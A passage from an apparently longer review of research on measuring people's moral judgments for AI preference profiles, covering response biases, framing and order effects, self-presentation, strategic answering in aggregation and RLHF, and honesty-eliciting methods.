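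The test, from economics, is called the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Suppose that in one scenario Maria could spare two million civilians and three million soldiers, but chooses to spare no civilians and six million soldiers. In another, she could spare no civilians and seven million soldiers, but chooses to spare two million civilians and no soldiers. If saving more people is better when nothing else changes, these choices contradict each other. The first implies that saving six million soldiers is better than saving two million civilians, and the second implies the reverse.

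Depending on the version of the story, between 71 and 78 percent of participants never contradicted themselves in this way across 21 scenarios. Simulated people who answered at random typically contradicted themselves 61 times. Anyone who always spares every civilian can't violate the axiom, but 71 percent of participants chose a compromise at least once, and in each version about six in ten of those who compromised still had no violations.

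Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind weighs moral values against each other and picks the option that feels most right. They present this as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory, in which an emotional alarm against doing harm competes with deliberate reasoning about consequences. Greene replied that his theory allows for compromises, but Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that it can't explain coherent ones.

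Coherence is weaker evidence about the mental process than this suggests. A respondent who always clicked the middle option would save half the civilians and half the soldiers. Apart from rounding and scenarios without a middle option, those choices would also satisfy the axiom, because they match a ranking of outcomes by the number of surviving civilians multiplied by the number of surviving soldiers. Most participants probably weren't doing this, since on average they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers.

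The weights also depended on the story. In a model of the average participant, civilians had 61 percent of the weight when neither group was willing to take part in the war, 49 percent when the civilians supported it, and 80 percent when the soldiers had volunteered. Someone can therefore be coherent in each situation without giving a civilian's life the same weight in all of them. Participants finished the study in about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether they would have made the same trade-offs a week later.

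### Which answers should count?

Suppose Maria gives past drinking a large weight in her first two sessions and almost none in her last two. An analyst could treat the sessions as noisy measurements of one view and average them, but this would give her a moderate weight that she never used. The analyst could instead favour her later answers, and some methods for training AI on human choices give recent choices more influence. Or the analyst could treat her as still learning what she thinks and keep asking until her answers settle.

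Keswani and colleagues argue that whether to rely on a person's early or later answers depends on why they changed. People who simplified may have been tired and stopped reading most of the facts, in which case their early answers are better evidence. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers are better. Tiredness from one 22-minute session should have worn off two days later, so boredom or practice seems a likelier cause. Boredom would still favor using the early answers, while practice would favor the later ones.

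Averaging a person's answers is a sensible default when they go back and forth, since there is no reason to trust a later answer more than an earlier one, but it is a bad way to handle a lasting change of mind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's results suggest that many changes over a week or two are of the back-and-forth kind.

Asking the same question repeatedly can help distinguish a change of mind from random variation. If Maria picks A three times and then B three times, her response stability is 50 percent, the same as if she had alternated, but the order suggests that she changed her mind. Six answers are only weak evidence of this, because a random ordering of three As and three Bs has a single switch one time in ten. With five of each, this happens less than one time in a hundred.

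Even when a respondent switches cleanly from one answer to another, the analyst can't tell from the switch alone whether she found a better reason or a faster way to finish the survey. To find out, the analyst could show her both answers and ask which she stands by, or test whether the change still appears in a much shorter session. The question must stay the same throughout, because moral judgments can also reverse when the task changes, as *Moral preference reversals* (2024) found.

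Stable answers need checking too, since Maria may repeat an answer because she remembers it, or because she looks at one fact and ignores the other seven. In the larger kidney study, the people with the most stable answers and models also had the simplest models. Some may have had firm principles, and others may have found a shortcut on the first day and kept using it.

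## How wording, order and answer options change judgments

Someone who answers the same question the same way every time may still answer differently when a researcher changes the wording, the order of the questions or the answer options. These influences, called response biases, can distort a profile more than random errors, which partly cancel out over many answers. A bias shifts answers in a consistent direction, so its effect may end up in the model's estimate of the person's moral weights.

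### When people can choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of adding such an option with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. They asked one group whether self-driving cars should kill men to save women or the reverse, and 87.7 percent chose to save women. A second group could also choose to have the car treat both equally, and 97.9 percent did.

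The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so the groups should have had similar views. If so, at least 85.6 percent of people (87.7 + 97.9 − 100) would save women when forced to choose but ignore gender when given that option. An analyst would infer a large weight on gender from the forced choice and none from the other question.

Bigman and Gray argue that a forced choice shows whom people favour when they cannot choose to treat everyone equally, and that people may not want cars to act on those preferences. They point out that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians, the answers might have revealed racial bias without showing that anyone wanted cars that discriminate by race.

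Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that forced choices measure how much each priority counts when it competes with others, which separate questions about age or gender can't show. They added that visitors who thought age shouldn't matter could have ignored it and based their choice on something else on the screen. If millions had done so, age would have had almost no effect. This is a good reply about age, but it doesn't address people who use gender only to break ties and would rather not use it at all.

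Awad and colleagues also noticed that "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had reworded the third option to say that the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With this wording, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions, but still 92.6 percent on gender. The third option's original wording therefore explains some of the support for equal treatment, but very little of it on gender.

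The Moral Machine team had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after judging 13 dilemmas, adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. On the sliders, visitors still clearly favoured the young, but the most common setting for gender was equal treatment. The sliders differed most from the choices on social status. Visitors had favoured doctors and executives over the homeless in the dilemmas, but mostly favoured neither on the sliders. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices, which probably made the two measures agree more than they otherwise would have.

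An "equal" option can also be defined in different ways. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) gave 102 people three versions of the option. Participants chose it 76 percent of the time when it meant staying on course, 67 percent when it meant choosing at random, and 61 percent when it meant alternating between the two kinds of victim. For age, 41 percent of answers were impartial, compared with 77 and 61 percent in Bigman and Gray's two studies.

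A survey could first ask whether a feature should count at all, then ask for a forced choice. That would separate features people use only to break ties from priorities they endorse, but the forced choice may itself change what people find acceptable. Berman and Kupor (2020) found that when some harm is unavoidable, people can come to want trade-offs they had refused.

Extra options can also affect choices between the original ones. In the attraction effect, people choosing between A and B become more likely to choose A when a third option is added that is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. Hao and Lewis (2024) found that differences in how people rank the options' features partly explain why only some people's choices reverse. The standard scoring formula can't represent this effect, because the scores it gives A and B don't depend on which other options are shown.

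### Mistaking inaction for a moral principle

Suppose a respondent called Omar has no view about age, but leaves the car on course 80 percent of the time. He answers 20 dilemmas that ask him to choose between sparing the young and sparing the old, and in 15 of them staying on course happens to spare the young.

| If the car stays on course | Dilemmas | Times Omar spares the young |
|---|---|---|
| The young survive | 15 | 12 |
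| The old survive | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 13 |

Omar spares the young 65 percent of the time, so a model with only a weight for age estimates that weight as ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, and his profile includes a principle he doesn't hold. If the analyst adds a weight for staying on course, the new weight is 1.39 and the weight for age falls to zero.

Researchers usually guard against this by designing the dilemmas so that staying on course spares each group equally often. Omar would then spare the young in about half of the dilemmas, and the analysis would no longer attribute to him a principle he doesn't hold. But balancing the dilemmas isn't enough when someone has both a principle and a habit. Suppose Maria's true weights are 1 for sparing the young and 2 for staying on course. She spares the young 95 percent of the time when that means staying on course and 27 percent when it means swerving,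 or 61 percent overall. A model without a weight for staying on course would estimate her weight for age at 0.45, less than half its true value. The same problem arises with people who tend to click on the left, so an analyst should swap the sides on which the options appear and also include a term for side in the model.

Neither correction explains why Omar stays on course. He may think it is wrong to redirect danger towards someone, think staying on course is the fairest rule, or just dislike intervening. The inaction parameter in the CNI model is ambiguous in the same way. To find out whether he is following a principle, the analyst has to ask him.

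### Judging acts separately or together

People can reverse their ranking of two acts when the task changes. *Moral preference reversals* describes six studies, with 719 participants, that compared two ways of killing one person to save others. One act was direct and violent but saved many people, while the other killed the victim through an intervening mechanism and saved only a few.

A conference poster about the project, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), gives these average ratings from 305 people. Higher numbers mean the act seemed more right.

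| How people saw the acts | Direct killing, 100 saved | Indirect killing, 5 saved |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of act only | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Both on the same page | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The ranking flipped, but only by 0.09 points. What stands out more is that a gap of 1.19 points disappeared.

Landy and colleagues found a much larger change when they removed one of the numbers and asked people to fill in the value that would make the two acts equally right. If Maria says that the direct killing would have to save 40 people, she implies that it is the better act when it saves 100. Participants implied that the direct killing was better for 92 percent of the pairs, but other participants who were asked to choose the better act picked it for only 60 percent. When 134 students did both kinds of task about two weeks apart, they favored the direct killing 86 percent of the time with the fill-in task and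 53 percent with choices or ratings. Random changes of mind wouldn't shift answers so far in one direction.

This is probably because the task changes how much attention people pay to the numbers. Violence is shocking on its own, but it is hard to know how much credit saving 100 lives deserves until you see the alternative of saving 5. Filling in a missing number makes people concentrate on numbers even more. Suppose Maria subtracts three points for direct violence. If each of the 95 additional lives saved is worth 0.02 points, they add 1.9 points and she prefers the indirect killing. If the task raises their value to 0.04 points each, they add 3.8 points and she prefers the direct killing.

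Landy and colleagues conclude that people sometimes construct moral judgments on the spot. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found similar reversals among 500 people who judged treatments. The participants prioritized effectiveness over quality of life more when they filled in numbers than when they chose between treatments or rated them.

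An analyst can use several tasks and include a term for each in the model. This will show how much a weight depends on the task, but not which version of the weight reflects the person's real view. It seems sensible to use the task most like the decision the profile will inform. For example, a committee that compares patients side by side should probably rely on side-by-side judgments.

### Earlier questions change later answers

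In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the effect of order on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), everyone rated switching a runaway boxcar onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of five. They also rated either pushing someone in front of it or dropping someone through a trapdoor.

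People rated the switch at 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, a move from slightly good to slightly bad. The average rating of the push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review on an online forum, describes a similar "ratchet" across studies of order: people make later judgments stricter but not laxer. It also reports that judgments of some cases are stable in any order, while judgments of more marginal cases are easier to shift.

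The order of the cases can determine whether a person's profile includes a principle. When the switch came first, 24 percent of people rated the switch and the push the same, and 45 percent did when the push came first. An analyst who used the difference between the two ratings to measure someone's objection to pushing would conclude that people who gave equal ratings had no such objection.

Philosophers were no less affected than other academics, even if they specialised in ethics or said they already had a stable opinion. Encouraging people to reflect, with a compulsory 15-second delay, roughly doubled the time they spent on these cases but didn't reduce the effect.

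The cases people have just judged can also influence the principles they endorse. Pushing someone and dropping them through a trapdoor both use the victim's death as a means of saving others. Yet 60 percent of the non-philosophers who had judged the push case said that killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect, compared with 50 percent of those who had judged the trapdoor case.

Researchers usually randomise the order of questions, which balances its effect across a sample. But if Maria saw the push first, her rating of the switch may still be a point too harsh. A statistical model with a term for order would adjust her rating by the average shift, which is the wrong amount if order affects her more or less than average. Putting related questions in different sessions may help, as long as she has forgotten the first question by the time she sees the second.

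### Saving lives or letting people die

In a framing effect, people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers about disasters, including a disease expected to kill 800 people. They could choose a programme that would save 200 people for certain, or a gamble with a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Of the philosophers, 32 percent chose the gamble when the first question they saw described how many people would be saved, and 79 percent chose it when that question described how many would die.

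Some of this may be a reasonable response to ambiguous wording, since "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that ambiguity explains their results, because the effect was weaker in the second question, which was just as ambiguous.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on how positive and negative descriptions affect moral judgments. In experiments that showed each description to a different group, the average effect was half a standard deviation. It fell to 0.22 standard deviations after a correction for unpublished studies with weaker results. The effect is probably real but smaller than in the published experiments.

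Comparing groups can't show how many individuals the wording affects. Suppose 60 percent of one group choose the safe programme when they read about lives saved, and 40 percent of another group choose it when they read about deaths. Here are two populations that would produce those results:

| What people would choose | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe under both wordings | 40% | 0% |
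| Gamble under both wordings | 40% | 0% |
| Safe only when reading about lives saved | 20% | 60% |
| Safe only when reading about deaths | 0% | 40% |

The wording changes the choices of 20 percent of people in the first population and of everyone in the second. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier meta-analysis for treating the difference between groups as the share of people whose judgments change, when it is only the minimum share.

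Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four kinds of framing effect by comparing each person's own answers. They concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. A study like this should also repeat some questions without rewording them, since people sometimes change their answers anyway. People may also recognise the second version of a question and copy their first answer, which could hide a framing effect.

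Averaging a person's answers to both wordings gives neither wording an advantage, but it can produce a moderate view the person never held, as can averaging answers from before and after a lasting change of mind. Letting people reconsider is more promising. In the main experiment in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. They gave different ratings to the two cases in 62 percent of the pairs, although the average gap in those pairs was only about 1.7 points on a six-point scale. People completely removed 38 percent of these inconsistencies when they judged the cases again one at a time, and 52 percent when they saw both cases on one screen. However, a consistent pair of answers can still be mistaken, and people left many inconsistencies in place even after recognising them.

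The word used for the judgment can also affect people's answers. *Wording effects in moral judgments* (O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2010) compared "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" across 15 stories. Varying the word between respondents lets researchers estimate its average effect, but not its effect on any one person.

### A repairman, a robot and its engineers

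Respondents may also apply different standards depending on who acts. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, described a runaway mine train to 1,002 American adults. Diverting it would kill one miner and save four. The researchers varied whom people judged:

| Who people judged | Diverting is permissible | They should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
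| A robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly, but were less willing to sacrifice the miner when the story mentioned the engineers. The evidence is moderate. On the "should" question, there is fairly strong evidence that judgments differed from those of the robot in the story without the engineers, but the differences from the repairman could be due to chance.

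Chen and Xie suggest that people may see programming a robot as turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or may object to letting a machine decide at all. They also cite research by Kneer and Viehoff on scarce resources, in which people were more likely to say that fairness should come before total welfare when the decision-maker was an AI than when it was a human. A profile built from a respondent's judgments about what a hospital committee should do may therefore be a poor guide to what that respondent wants from hospital software.

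The questions in the two columns also measure different judgments. In total, 89 people said diverting the train was impermissible but should happen, and 43 said it was permissible but shouldn't happen. An analyst who asked only one question and assumed people would answer the other the same way would be wrong about roughly one person in eight.

The simplest precaution is to name the agent whose decisions the profile is meant to guide, but respondents must still imagine the details. For example, Chen and Xie didn't say whether the engineers had written explicit rules for the robot or trained it on data, and people might judge the two cases differently.

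### Extreme ratings and automatic agreement

Ratings also depend on how people use the scale. As with Clearer Thinking's slider, people who favour the ends get larger weights. If Maria rates four acts 0, 2, 3 and 5 for wrongness and Omar rates them 1.25, 2.25, 2.75 and 3.75, her fitted weights will be twice as large as his. An analyst can subtract each person's average rating and divide by the spread of their ratings, which makes the two profiles the same. But if Omar really sees smaller moral differences between the acts than Maria does, this correction removes a real difference between the two people.

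Schwitzgebel and Cushman reduced the problem by also checking whether each person gave two cases the same rating. This helps with people who favour one end of the scale, but someone who uses only two or three points will produce many ties by chance.

Agreement bias is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of what they claim. Suppose Maria is neutral about loyalty, a 3 on a five-point agreement scale, but the bias adds a point to each of her ratings. She gives a 4 to the statement "loyalty matters". Questionnaire designers often add a reversed statement, such as "loyalty doesn't matter". She gives that a 4 too, which becomes a 2 when the analyst flips the scale, so her two scores average to the correct 3.

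Reversed statements work less well for people with strong views. If Maria's true score for loyalty were 5, she couldn't add a point to the first statement. She would still give the reversed one a 2 instead of a 1, so her average would be 4.5. Reversed statements are also easy to misread, and someone who misses the word "doesn't" will seem to have no firm view.

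## Answering to impress or to steer the result

Some respondents understand the question but knowingly give an answer that isn't their own view. Suppose Maria thinks it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, but tells an interviewer it is wrong because she doesn't want to seem cold. This is self-presentation, which means shaping an answer to influence what others think of the respondent.

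Now suppose she answers in private, but knows that a hospital will average everyone's answers and use the result to allocate kidneys. She thinks other people care too little about patients' children, so she pretends to care about nothing else. This is strategic answering, which means misreporting one's judgment to change the outcome.

The two problems need different remedies. Hiding Maria's name removes most of her reason to impress anyone, but she can still gain by exaggerating. Repeating the questions won't reliably expose either habit, because someone who wants to look kind this week will probably want to look kind next week.

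### Seeming warm or seeming competent

*The strategic moral self* (Rom and Conway, 2018) reports seven studies of self-presentation in moral dilemmas. The first three tested whether people know how their answers make them look. In one, 200 Americans read about townspeople hiding from murderous soldiers with a baby whose cries would give everyone away unless someone smothered it. Some participants judged the dilemma and rated their own warmth and competence. Others judged it and predicted how a stranger would rate them. The rest learned how a student called Brad had answered, then rated him.

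Participants rated Brad's warmth at 5.0 out of 7 when he refused to smother the baby and 4.0 when he agreed to. People saw themselves as fairly warm whichever answer they gave, but they expected strangers' ratings to depend on their answer. Those who refused predicted a warmth rating of 5.2, and those who agreed predicted 3.4.

In the second study, some of the 373 participants imagined that a stranger had heard the wrong answer. Their predictions followed the answer the stranger believed they had given, so they were judging the impression an answer makes, not just describing themselves. The third study found the same pattern for warmth among German students with a wider set of dilemmas. Rom and Conway conclude that people also expect to look more competent when they accept the harm, but the evidence for this is weaker because the differences in predicted competence in the first two studies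 could easily be due to chance.

The next three studies tested whether people act on this knowledge. The average ratings below come from *Impression Formation and Impression Management* (Rom, 2017), a dissertation that includes all seven studies. A rating of 1 means the harm is unacceptable, and 7 means it is acceptable.

| Situation | Warmth emphasised | Competence emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Study described as a test of emotional or logical ability | 4.1 | 4.7 |
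| Imagined interview for a job as a military doctor | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Imagined scholarship interview, answer to the interviewers | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Imagined scholarship interview, private answer | 5.3 | 5.2 |

The scholarship study is the most informative. Reading that the ideal scholar is "good-natured" changed people's public answers by about one point, as large an effect as question order had on judgments of the runaway boxcar. It didn't change their private answers, which it would have done if it had simply put people in a caring mood.

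But the interviews weren't real. The same people also reported what the interviewers expected, what they themselves privately thought and what they would say. Asking for both a private and a public answer suggests that the two should differ. The study is good evidence that people know how to adapt their answers and are willing to say they would, but it doesn't show how often they do so in a real interview, let alone in a web survey with no audience.

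The last study suggests people have a reason to adapt their explanations too. When 401 participants read Brad's answer with a short justification, emotional reasons raised his warmth rating from 4.8 to 5.1, and logical reasons raised his competence rating from 4.7 to 5.0. So analysts who build profiles from people's own words can't assume those words are free of self-presentation.

Self-presentation could also explain some differences between groups. Women tend to reject sacrificial harm more often than men, and researchers usually attribute this to empathy, hormones or upbringing. Rom suggests that women may also face more pressure to appear warm. The seven studies didn't test this, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that groups whose public answers differ also differ in their private principles.

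*Integrity and Moral Flexibility* suggests that respondents who say they stick to their principles don't warrant extra trust. In this experiment, 433 people rated their own integrity and then said how willing they were to choose the utilitarian option in several dilemmas. In one condition, choosing that option signalled high integrity, and in the other, choosing the deontological option did. People leaned towards whichever option made them look principled, and those who claimed the most integrity shifted the most. This remained true after the researchers controlled for sex, other moral traits and the pressure to give the experimenters what they wanted.

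A more charitable explanation is that people who care about integrity took the signal as a real moral reason. Either way, an analyst who gave extra weight to people who call themselves principled would favour the respondents whose answers depended most on how the researchers presented the options.

### Teaching a machine to be fair

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments that used the ultimatum game to study how people behave when their choices will train an AI. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so rejecting a low offer means giving up money to insist on fairness.

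The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make offers. These participants changed how they played in order to teach the AI to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments of this kind. In the second, more than 330 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. One group expected to meet the AI they were training in a later session, another expected that only other people would meet it, and a control group heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did. The researchers found no difference between the two training groups, so the hope of getting better offers later can't fully explain the extra rejections.

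Insisting on fairness was very cheap, though. The researchers picked one round at random and paid participants 5 percent of what they had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was picked, or about 0.6 cents on average. People might insist on fairness less often if it cost them more.

It is also unclear how deliberately people were steering the AI. In the 2024 experiments, Treiman and colleagues invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained the AI before kept up their new behaviour, which the researchers interpret as a habit. This is some evidence against the idea that they had been calculating all along, since they no longer had anything to steer. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool acknowledges that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and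 that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this by changing the AI's task to learning how to respond to offers, including offers that some participants would make in a later session. A selfish participant who planned ahead should accept low offers, both to earn money immediately and to teach the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, so the researchers concluded that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train AI.

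Part of the effect in the 2023 experiments may also have come from participants wanting to look good. The training groups saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that an AI was learning from them, and the control group didn't. The picture may have made people feel watched.

A profile fitted to the training groups' choices would put more weight on fairness than the same people do in ordinary play. That is a mistake if the profile is meant to describe their behavior, but it may not be if the profile will guide a machine, since people can sincerely want a machine to insist on fairness more than they do themselves.

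### How a majority can cancel out a minority

Averaging everyone's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, can give a minority less than its proportional share of decisions even when everyone is honest. In the earlier example, 70 percent of people cared about only one feature and 30 percent about only another, and the minority won 26 percent of the disputes. Suppose the majority cares only about how many lives a car saves, and the minority cares only about saving the young. If we list the weight on lives first and the weight on youth second, the majority's weights are (1, 0) and the minority's are (0, 1). These are at right angles when drawn as arrows.

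The honest average, (0.7, 0.3), points 23.2 degrees away from the majority's arrow, towards the minority's. Dividing this angle by the 90 degrees between the two groups' arrows gives the minority's 26 percent.

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, the researchers ask what happens when groups can lie. Suppose the minority stays honest, but the majority pretends to prefer saving the old and reports (0.90, −0.43). This arrow is tilted 25.4 degrees away from the minority's. The average becomes

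0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0)

The two groups' weights on youth cancel out, and the majority wins every dispute.

| Majority reports | Minority reports | Average | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), honest | (0, 1), honest | (0.70, 0.30) | 26% |
| (0.90, −0.43) | (0, 1), honest | (0.63, 0) | 0% |
| (1, 0), honest | (−0.43, 0.90) | (0.57, 0.27) | 28% |

The last row shows the minority's best lie when the majority is honest. By pretending to want fewer lives saved, the minority gains only two percentage points. A minority with a share α of the population can pull the average at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)) away from the majority's report, which is 25.4 degrees when α is 0.3. The majority can always compensate for a pull of this size.

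The second row is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither group could do better by changing only its own report. The researchers consider only equilibria in which nobody chooses a report at random. They prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium, and that one exists only if the angle between the groups' true weights is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)). The limit is about 155 degrees for a minority of 30 percent and about 125 degrees for one of 45 percent. If two groups of similar size want nearly opposite things, at least one will always have a reason to change its report.

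These proofs assume a very simplified population with only two groups, where everyone within a group agrees and all possible trade-offs are equally common. People report their weights directly instead of answering questions, and every report has the same overall length, so nobody can gain influence just by claiming to care more. In the Moral Machine models, by contrast, someone who answers very consistently gets larger weights, so a determined minority could counter the majority by answering that way.

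The researchers argue informally that the members of a group don't have to conspire, because each person could work out the best lie alone if they knew the group sizes and the direction of the average. Their argument is reasonable for a small committee but much less so for the Moral Machine, where one visitor in 1.3 million can hardly move the average and so has little reason to lie.

### Aggregation rules that discourage lying

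One remedy is to take the median of each weight instead of the mean. If most people's weight on youth is zero, Maria can't move the median by raising hers from 1 to 100. But in the example above, 70 percent of people have exactly the majority's weights, so the medians are also the majority's weights, and the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. The majority has no reason to lie because the median already gives it the result it could have got by lying under the mean.

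Another remedy is random dictatorship, in which the software picks one respondent at random and follows that person's profile. Lying can only hurt Maria, because her answers matter only if the software picks her, and in that case she wants it to follow her real views. The minority also has a fair chance of getting its way, since the software picks one of its members 30 percent of the time. Critics object that the method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked. With real survey data, that person could also be someone who clicked answers at random.

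*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies the same problem in a common way of training AI, where the system learns from people's comparisons of its possible outputs. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. The paper shows that existing methods aren't strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In its example, this person pulls the system towards an outcome only they want by claiming to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

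They also prove that if *k* people give feedback, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve at most 1/*k* of the average satisfaction that the best policy would achieve. The proof uses the classic voting theorem that a rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter can be terrible for everyone else, and the two options may both be nearly worthless to everyone.

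Random dictatorship, for example, can pass over a compromise that nearly everyone would be happy with. Suppose ten people each have a favourite policy that is useless to the other nine, and there is also a compromise that all ten like almost as much as their favourite. Random dictatorship picks one person's favourite, which leaves the other nine with a policy that is useless to them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates each person's weights with a margin of error, takes the median of each weight across people, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. The limit on what anyone can gain by lying halves each time people give four times as many answers. For a Moral Machine visitor with 14 answers and 23 weights, this limit would be too loose to offer much protection.

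A more serious problem for moral dilemmas is that the guarantee assumes the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Under that assumption, sparing more of the young would never mean saving fewer lives overall. Moral dilemmas are hard because they force such trade-offs, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### Encouraging honesty when nobody knows the true answer

Researchers can sometimes check answers about tax evasion against official records. Such checks have shown that people admit to less than half of the real amount of business tax evasion, social security fraud and cheating. No record shows whether Maria truly thinks a parent should get the kidney, so researchers have to rely on methods that make honesty easier or more rewarding.

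Anonymity is the simplest remedy. If nobody can connect Maria's answers to her, she can't use them to impress anyone, although she may still want to look good to herself. The scholarship study suggests that privacy matters, but its participants only imagined answering privately or publicly. Anonymity doesn't prevent strategic answering, because an anonymous exaggeration still counts towards the average. It also makes it easier for one person, or a program, to answer many times. An analyst who wants to build a profile over several sessions needs at least a code that connects one person's answers, and some respondents may not trust that code.

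Randomised response protects people even if the researcher knows their names. Suppose a survey asks whether hospitals should put citizens ahead of foreigners. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. If 65 percent of people say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 15 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 30 percent of people hold this view.

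If Maria says "yes", there is only a 46 percent chance (0.30/0.65) that she means it. This protects her but makes her answer much less useful for a profile. An analyst could allow for the coin in the model, but even estimating the 30 percent figure takes more than four times as many answers for the same precision. If she answers hundreds of similar questions, the pattern will eventually reveal her views anyway. The method also can't stop someone from ignoring the coin to steer the result.

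Researchers have tested randomised response mainly on behaviour, such as cheating, rather than on judgments about what is right. Even for behaviour, a method that produces more admissions isn't necessarily more accurate, because some people misunderstand the instructions and admit to things they haven't done. *The Social Desirability Atlas* cites *More Is Not Always Better*, a study by Marc Höglinger and Ben Jann that checked randomised response against individuals' actual behaviour.

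The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, pays people for honesty without knowing the truth. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. They earn a bonus if their answer is surprisingly common, meaning more common than people predicted, and another for accurate predictions. The first part of the score is

score = ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

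Suppose 40 percent of respondents say an act is wrong, but the typical prediction was that 25 percent would. Each respondent who says it is wrong scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The 60 percent who say it is acceptable each score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, because the typical prediction for that answer was 75 percent.

A bonus for answers that turn out more common than people predicted rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. If Maria thinks the act is wrong, she will usually expect that view to be more common than others predict, so her honest answer is also her best guess at which answer will earn the bonus. This works only if she expects others to be honest too. The bonus is usually small, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who cares a lot about which policy wins.

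The evidence for the serum is mixed. Large experiments with coin flips and dice, where researchers know what honest reports should look like overall, supported it. *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge* (Schoenegger, 2021) proposed using it in experimental philosophy, which surveys people's intuitions about philosophical questions, and found that it changed people's answers on rating scales. *Taking a closer look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* tried to replicate this result with a research plan fixed in advance and found no significant difference between people offered the serum and people who simply received a payment. In another preregistered experiment with 877 people, those offered the serum were less willing to agree with socially undesirable statements, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

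Even a clear change in people's answers wouldn't prove that they had become more honest, because they may just have thought harder about what others would say. There is currently little reason to expect the serum to make a moral profile more accurate.

### Proved possible, seldom observed

People sometimes try to steer a system that learns from them. Treiman and colleagues mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages, and it was offline within 16 hours. But they were causing trouble rather than answering questions about right and wrong.

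Mathematical proofs show that averaging rewards dishonest groups, and the ultimatum games show that people change their behaviour when they know a machine will learn from it. But none of these experiments found people misreporting their moral views to shift an average. Most respondents to moral surveys have little reason to try, since their answers don't decide anything.

Strategic answering is a more realistic worry in small groups whose answers have consequences. In the survey for the Pittsburgh food charity, for example, a recipient could have gained by exaggerating the importance of whatever favoured their own organisation. The accuracy of the individual models can't rule this out, because a model can predict consistent exaggeration as well as it predicts honest answers.

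Treiman and colleagues suggest extending their research to real decisions such as kidney allocation. A useful experiment would be to tell some respondents that their answers will set the policy, and also to vary what respondents hear about other people's answers. Someone who wants to steer the average should favor children more strongly after hearing that others give them no weight, and less strongly after hearing that others give them a large weight. Someone who wants to fit in would do the reverse.

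## Who answers, and whom the answers represent

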